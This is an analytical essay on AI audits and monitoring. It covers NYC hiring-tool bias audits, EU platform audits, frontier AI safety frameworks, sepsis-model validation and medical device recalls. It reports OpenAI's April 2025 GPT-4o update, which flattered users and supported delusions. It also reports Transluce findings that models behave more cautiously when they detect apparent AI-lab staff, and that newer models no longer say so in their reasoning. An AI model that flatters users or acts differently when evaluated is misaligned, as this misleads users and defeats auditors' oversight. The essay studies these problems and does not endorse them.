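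Privacy is harder to protect because good monitoring needs personal data. Someone has to link each alert to a patient's diagnosis, and a chatbot's developer may have to read private conversations to learn how people use it. Waltersdorfer and colleagues argue that organisations should choose what to log based on the questions an auditor needs to answer, rather than collect everything they can. For instance, measuring the sepsis tool's sensitivity requires the score, time, software version and final diagnosis, but not the doctor's notes.

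Subgroup checks need highly sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The European Union's amended AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The deletion requirement is hard to reconcile with ongoing monitoring, which has to repeat the same check the next year.

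The most serious objection is that monitoring finds harm after people have suffered it. In the sepsis example, the staff need 109 cases for their test. A tool with 70% sensitivity misses about 33 of them, compared with about 22 at 80% sensitivity. The tool therefore misses about 11 more patients before the hospital learns that sensitivity has fallen, though the nurses may notice some of them in time.

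A hospital can limit the harm a faulty tool does before monitoring detects the problem. It can first run the tool silently, comparing its scores with the doctors' diagnoses while nobody acts on them, and then switch on the alerts one ward at a time. Input tests can also reveal some faults before any patient is harmed. These measures work for harms that are frequent, limited and correctable, as most harms from a sepsis alert or a credit score are. They offer much less protection if a model could help someone release a dangerous virus, because an outbreak might be the first clear sign of a problem in real use.

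## Does passing a compliance audit show that a system is safe?

Supporters of compliance audits argue that common rules make safe systems more likely and that audits expose failures, but few would claim that a pass proves a system safe. Critics answer that a pass shows only that somebody followed a procedure. Both sides can be right about the same audit, because the procedure may have a lot or very little to do with safety. They disagree about how often unsafe systems pass.

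Suppose that 80 of every 100 systems in some field are safe, and that 95% of the safe ones pass their audit. If 90% of the unsafe ones also pass, 81% of the systems that pass are safe, hardly more than the 80% among all systems. If only 30% of the unsafe ones pass, the figure rises to 93%. The value of a pass depends heavily on how many unsafe systems also pass, which regulators seldom know.

Whether passing a compliance audit shows that a system is safe depends partly on the kind of assurance the auditor gives. Procedural assurance is confidence that an organisation took the required steps, and substantive assurance is confidence that those steps worked. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives only procedural assurance, because it covers a company's processes and not how its products perform. Critics suspect the same of most compliance audits.

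### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, took effect in July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

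The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. Two employers using the same CV-ranking software can therefore have different duties. An employer that interviews whoever the software ranks highest needs an audit, while one that gives the ranking and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not.

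The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the four-fifths rule of thumb corresponds to a ratio of 0.8.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide the differences that matter most to applicants. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and 310 of the men and 190 of the women score above the median. The rates are 51.7% and 47.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, then 6.7% of the men and 2.5% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.38, and the audit doesn't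 have to report it.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so no ratio is too low to pass. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 meets the audit requirement once it publishes the figure, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool's scores predict job performance.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers and from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between ratios for a single position and ratios for all positions together. The following invented figures show how much this can matter:

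| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering jobs | 40 of 200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 300 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 1.00 |

The tool selects women at well under four-fifths of the men's rate in both kinds of job, but the combined figures show equal rates because more women applied for the jobs that were easier to get.

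### The search for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports, as job-seekers might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers about possible omissions. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, with 11 employers publishing both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

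The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, which would be a violation. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because employers judge whether the law applies to them and the law offers no formal way to challenge their judgement. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that visibly complied, but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

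The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

Some employers may nevertheless have kept unfavourable audits to themselves. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors also said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold, an impact ratio of 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, about 2%, were below it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

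An employer whose audit finds a low ratio has a rational motive not to publish it. Publishing gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue, while a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500. Employers with good results have much less to lose by publishing, so the published results probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### Missing data in 116 published audits

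For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer, and by November 2024 they had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 separate audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study's 2% than it seems to, because the 2% is a share of ratios rather than audits, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. The later sample was also much larger.

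A more basic problem is that auditors often did not know who the applicants were. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have had. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

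*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to that group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, it would rise to 1.27.

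Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in this worst case. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, 28% of the ratios were still too uncertain to show that a tool met the 0.8 threshold.

When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, an auditor may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups whatever the tool does, so this kind of audit can't distinguish a biased tool from a fair one.

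Companies still presented the results as proof. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line never reached the department.

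The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, none of which has been established in a formal proceeding. The comparison suggests that a superficial reviewer will accept many audits that a careful one would question. It doesn't cover employers that published no audit, because all 32 companies were already known to have published one.

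The city may have had more power than it used. Wright and colleagues describe the law as giving the department no authority to investigate without a complaint. But Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the Comptroller considered the department allowed to enforce the law proactively, but found it rarely did. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without a new law.

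The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up procedures for finding violations other than through complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter more, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them and so have little reason to complain.

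### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is much broader than Local Law 144, which has a single measure. Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they meet their duties. Some of these duties are specific, such as confirming receipt when a user reports illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services, including those from the algorithms that recommend content. Auditors have a right to all relevant data. These audits should therefore reveal much more if narrow scope and poor access were the only reasons compliance audits reveal so little.

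The first round of platform audits, published in late 2024, is good evidence that audits make failures visible. According to KPMG, 18 of 19 platforms received an adverse or qualified report overall. Compact (2026) reports that Wikipedia was the exception. A European Commission official told MLex that the auditors had worked "diligently", that the round was largely a success and that many companies were already correcting themselves.

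The second round followed in late 2025. KPMG (2026) compared the opinions in the two rounds:

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms may have corrected their faults, but more lenient auditors, or auditors who examined fewer of the difficult duties, could have produced the same figures. KPMG is not a neutral observer, since it audited TikTok in the first round.

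Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) gives reasons to take the less favourable explanations seriously. He read most of the first reports and objected most to what the auditors had left out. The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Both omitted the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that an audit is especially useful when a regulator already suspects a violation.

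Auditors also tended to avoid deciding what the law required. EY used the text of each duty as its criterion and, where Facebook's managers had defined a vague word, added their definition. For instance, Facebook defined "timely" handling of certain complaints as within 72 hours. A platform that meets its own definition will receive a positive opinion even if a court would have expected 24 hours. Holznagel still sees some value in disclosing these definitions, because outsiders can now criticise them.

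When the auditors did examine risk assessments, they mostly looked at procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds behind the company's risk scores, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. He also found few signs of extensive testing. The EY, KPMG and Deloitte reports he cites explicitly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a positive audit opinion about whether YouTube's recommendations harm teenagers.

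By contrast, FTI Consulting, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter), examined X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and reported that it had seen no evidence of "robust and effective" assessment. FTI also used readability tests as a measurable criterion for whether X's terms and conditions met a duty to use plain language. It found many more violations than the other auditors did, though X may also have committed more. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, instead of working towards FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

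The contrast between FTI and EY suggests that the law itself did not limit auditors to checking procedure. An auditor with the same mandate reached conclusions about substance, but it then lost X as a client, which other auditors will have noticed whatever X's reasons were.

### AI companies' safety frameworks

Audits of frontier AI often check whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks, as audits in Illinois will from 2028. How much an audit can show therefore depends on how specific those frameworks are.

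In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they took their criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The 65 weighted criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more reviewed them for consistency.

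Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. They also assessed only what the frameworks promise, so the scores don't measure how careful a company is in practice or whether it follows its own framework.

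Commitments to audits varied widely. For internal audit, Microsoft scored highest with 50%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0%. The scores for external audit and review show why the kind of assurance matters:

| Company | Score | Commitment in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual outside audits of compliance with the framework, and outside advice on evaluations |
| Anthropic | 75% | Outside reviews about once a year, limited to procedure |
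| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into systems or provoke failures |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | No concrete commitment to an independent audit |

A higher score here does not mean better evidence of safety. Anthropic's framework expressly limited the reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", whereas OpenAI scored lower but promised tests of whether its safeguards work. Both kinds of check are useful because each can miss problems that the other would find. A compliance review could confirm that a developer had tested its filter against biological weapons requests and that the right committee had approved the result, even if the filter still let through one request in five. Testthe filter directly, and it might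 prove sound even though the developer had skipped every other promised test. G42's score calls for extra caution because SaferAI helped write that company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Auditors who wanted to test the controls would also lack criteria for judging the results. No company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). If a company's framework commits it only to reducing risk to "acceptable" levels, an auditor can check that a manager accepted the risk but cannot show that the manager was wrong. All 12 companies also scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

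Companies can also change the criteria. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to outside tests of its safeguards, but the August version did not. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic released version 3 of its framework, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues compare this favourably with unexplained revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, from May 2025, so they may not reflect its current commitments. An auditor who checks a company only against its latest framework could give it an equally clean report before and after it weakened a commitment.

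### Bad laws or a bad method

Defenders of compliance audits can fairly object that most of this evidence concerns particular laws. In New York, employers decide whether the law applies to them, the law sets no minimum ratio, and the city hardly enforced it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) also describes the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. These weaknesses are not inherent in compliance audits. Legislators could require every employer above a certain size to declare which hiring software it uses, and require the vendor to supply the data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits, a standard format and checks on more protected groups. Requiring ratios to be reported for each position, at the employer's actual cut-off score, would close two of the worst gaps.

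Enforcement may already be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies on such investigations, so it has some interest in making them sound likely, but the extra resources address the reason the department gave for its inactivity.

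The objection is weaker for the Digital Services Act. Its scope is broad, its auditors have a right to data, and the European Commission was actively investigating platforms. Most of the large accounting firms still checked only procedure on the hardest questions. This may be partly because an auditor can defend a procedural finding with a document, while a judgement on whether a recommendation algorithm harms people invites a dispute with the client. Legislators can reduce this temptation by specifying tests as well as duties. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A cautious auditor making these choices will tend to pick whatever is easiest to defend.

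The findings so far support the critics' view that a pass under any of these regimes is weak evidence of safety, because an unsafe system could often have obtained one. They also support the supporters' view that a well-documented failure, as in FTI's audit of X, is more informative, because it identifies a specific duty and fault. A compliance audit could still give substantive assurance. If sector assessors first required a sepsis tool to catch at least 80 of every 100 cases on an independent sample from the hospital, passing the audit would be direct evidence about patients' safety.

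### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would compare rates of harm in audited and unaudited systems. Nobody can do this well for New York's law because researchers do not know which employers use the tools. A simple comparison would also be misleading. Careful companies may be more willing to undergo an audit, which would make audits look more effective than they are. Audited companies may also record more of their own incidents, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

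Regulators could avoid the first problem by introducing audits in stages and choosing by lottery which companies go first. If 4% of unaudited systems caused a serious incident each year and audits halved that rate to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for hiring software or credit scoring, but not for frontier AI, where only a dozen or so companies have published frameworks.

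Solving the second problem requires a measure of harm that does not depend on the companies. In hiring, researchers can already get one from experiments with invented résumés, such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's. If New York tightens enforcement, they could measure the gap between groups there and in similar cities before and after the change. They would also need to check whether employers had responded by switching the software off, because a smaller gap in New York might then be due to the tool's absence rather than the audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

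Where systems are few or harms are rare, regulators could test the auditors instead. They could take a system with ten known faults, such as a biased score for one group or a filter that fails in another language, and have several firms audit it without telling them the faults. The share of faults that the firms missed would give a rough estimate of how often an unsafe system passes. A pass would be some evidence of safety if good auditors found nine of the ten faults, but much weaker evidence if they found only two and still reported that all the paperwork was in order.

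## Do test results still hold in a new place or after a change?

Even an audit that finds every fault covers only one version of a system, at one site and with one group of users. Other people then rely on the result elsewhere or a year later, and experts disagree about how far they can. The US system for medical devices is based on the assumption that results hold fairly well in new places, since the FDA clears a device once and any hospital in the country may then buy it. Vadlamani and colleagues are more sceptical of tests done before release, because the data, the users and even the uses change afterwards.

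The answer affects how money should be spent. If results hold in new places, one thorough test before release can serve hundreds of hospitals, and monitoring can be light. If they don't, each hospital needs its own test before it switches a system on. If results also go out of date, each hospital has to keep testing.

### Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan

In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

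They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 septic patients, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, as it flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

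Part of the gap came from a different definition of success, rather than from the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question. The model might have looked much better at Michigan, too, if the researchers had scored it Epic's way. An assessor who read Epic's test report critically could have found this problem before any hospital used the model.

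Later studies of the same model give more direct evidence of how its performance varies between hospitals. Research at nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations, from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic had reported. Differences in method may explain some of that range, but a hospital could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figure alone.

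### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the first large outside test of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model before they switched it on.

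| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time, the AUC at three sites matched or exceeded Epic's figure, and Michigan's was slightly lower. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

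The thresholds varied much more. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its septic patients. If it had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer, probably far fewer. A developer can therefore be right about how well its model ranks patients but recommend a threshold that is badly wrong for a particular hospital.

The share of correct alerts can change even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose it catches 60% of septic patients and wrongly flags 6% of the others, as it did at Emory. In a hospital where 40 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 24 of them and 58 other patients, so 29% of the alerts are correct. In a hospital with 20 septic patients per 1,000, it flags 12 of them and 59 others, so 17% are correct. Nurses there would get about five false alarms for each true one, twice as many as at the first hospital.

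Local routines also matter, since the same software will be less useful in a hospital with a slow laboratory. The model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out septic patients who fell ill before that result arrived. These excluded patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory but 30% at Michigan.

Every site in the study had tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how well it would have worked at a new site without tuning. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

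### Clinical evidence and recalls of medical devices

One model from one company can't show how common such problems are. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, about three quarters of them for radiology. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and reported that there was none for 24%. For the other 20%, they gave no information either way.

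Even where there was a study, the summaries revealed little about whether its results would hold elsewhere. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials, and more than half of the summaries didn't state the study's design. Fewer than a third gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients can seldom tell from the summaries whether a device works for its patients. Evidence that devices help patients is rarer still, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

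Two studies have compared this evidence with later recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices with FDA recall records and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

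Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to Windecker's 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but the link looked much weaker once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences. For devices with missing information, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Hardware may account for part of the raw difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but 2.1% of software-only devices, and a scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to its AI.

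The timing and causes of recalls are some evidence of whether new places or later changes do more damage. In Lee and colleagues' data, 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance. This suggests faults that were there from the start or appeared as soon as ordinary hospitals used the device, though many devices were too new to have had a late recall. Diagnostic or measurement errors, lost or delayed functions, and physical or biochemical hazards accounted for 180 of the events. That leaves two for all other causes, including changes after release, although some bad updates may be among the measurement errors. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them. Such problems can occur when a hospital differs from the original test setting.

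But recalls are a crude measure, because a manufacturer recalls a device when somebody notices a fault and reports it. If a device's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital that never checks, it will probably stay in use.

### How many hospitals test locally

A 2025 study led by Paige Nong found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. Local tests were more common at hospitals that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Those hospitals have the skills to run such tests, but hospitals that buy a model have more reason to doubt that its results will hold at their own site.

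A later survey by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, gives higher figures. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated at least some of it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after putting it into use. ONC's accuracy figure for 2023 was already 80%, so the difference between 61% and 82% doesn't mean that testing jumped. Testing mainly became more thorough, with the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models rising from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

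Only about half of the hospitals answered, and the survey records whether they evaluated a model, not how well. A hospital that checked a model on 30 patients and one that ran a year-long silent trial could give the same answer. Evaluation is also getting harder as hospitals adopt generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the rate a year earlier. The most common use was writing clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and written notes have no simple equivalent of sensitivity.

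### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The developer of a general-purpose model can change it for everyone at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

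OpenAI had tested this version before release, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it. The company trusted the figures over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

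Staff then watched early use and user feedback for two days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively, including by supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

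The cause seems to have been a combination of changes OpenAI made to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreement. An auditor who reviewed each change separately could have approved them all and missed their combined effect.

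This case offers evidence for both monitoring and testing before release. Monitoring found within three days what the tests had missed, but a sycophancy test would have taken little effort, and OpenAI had ignored a warning from people who used the model before release. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour of this kind. The fault was also unusually easy to find through monitoring, because it appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people. Monitoring would have taken much longer to find a fault that appeared only in, for example, questions asked in Finnish about drug doses.

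### Whether outside auditors can keep pace

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A three-month outside audit would probably have described a version that OpenAI had already replaced. Brundage and colleagues propose "Living assessments, not stale PDFs", but in 2026 people still disagreed about whether auditors could keep assessments up to date.

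The dispute became more urgent on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. To make a slowdown verifiable, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called the proposal naive. Chiodo said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He added that an audit team would need an expert for every role in the development team. On that view, keeping pace depends partly on staffing, and the number of auditors has to grow with the companies.

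A harder problem is that test results may not hold for the public even on the day of the test, with the model unchanged, because an auditor is an unusual user. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length with apparent employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so an auditor can't easily tell when this is happening.

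Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when nothing suggests an audit. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right. Samples of real use can show whether the auditor's results match what the public gets, but somebody still has to look for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

More access alone won't show whether test results still hold, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Governments may not wait for better methods. LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Auditors are unlikely to keep up with frontier models by repeating full audits, so they will need automated tests that run on every new version.

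### Systems whose results last

There is also good evidence for relying on earlier results. A developer can lock a system so that the software doesn't change after the test, which lets evidence build up. A small hospital that needs more than five years to collect enough sepsis cases can then count all of them towards one version. But locking keeps only the software the same. The first Epic model was a logistic regression, a formula that doesn't change with use, and its results still varied widely between hospitals.

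Test results are also more likely to hold when the patient population is stable. At all four sites in the 2026 study, the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years after the new model arrived. Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from different rates of sepsis. A hospital with similar findings has less reason to repeat every test each month. Lee and colleagues estimated that 91.8% of the 950 AI-enabled devices in their study would have no recall within five years of clearance, which is reassuring even if some faults went unnoticed.

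The second Epic model is the best example of old evidence remaining useful after a large change. Epic replaced the whole model, each site tuned it on local records before use, and the developer's figures then held. In the US, manufacturers can get FDA approval in advance for planned changes to a device, and this case suggests that such plans can work. It is weaker evidence that the results last, because the researchers collected their data straight after the switch, for only two months at Emory and at most about a year and a half elsewhere.

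### Which claims age fast

Claims about the past rarely go out of date. If a company trained its model on records from 20 hospitals in 2024, that will still be true in 2030. A claim about how well a locked model ranks patients can probably hold for years in hospitals like those in the test, if their patients and equipment stay much the same. Claims about thresholds and false alarms transfer less well and can be wrong on the first day at a new hospital, so a test there before the alerts go live is more useful than another test at the developer's own sites. Claims about the behaviour of a chatbot that changes every few weeks go out of date fastest, so most of the effort there should go into testing each version and monitoring it in use.

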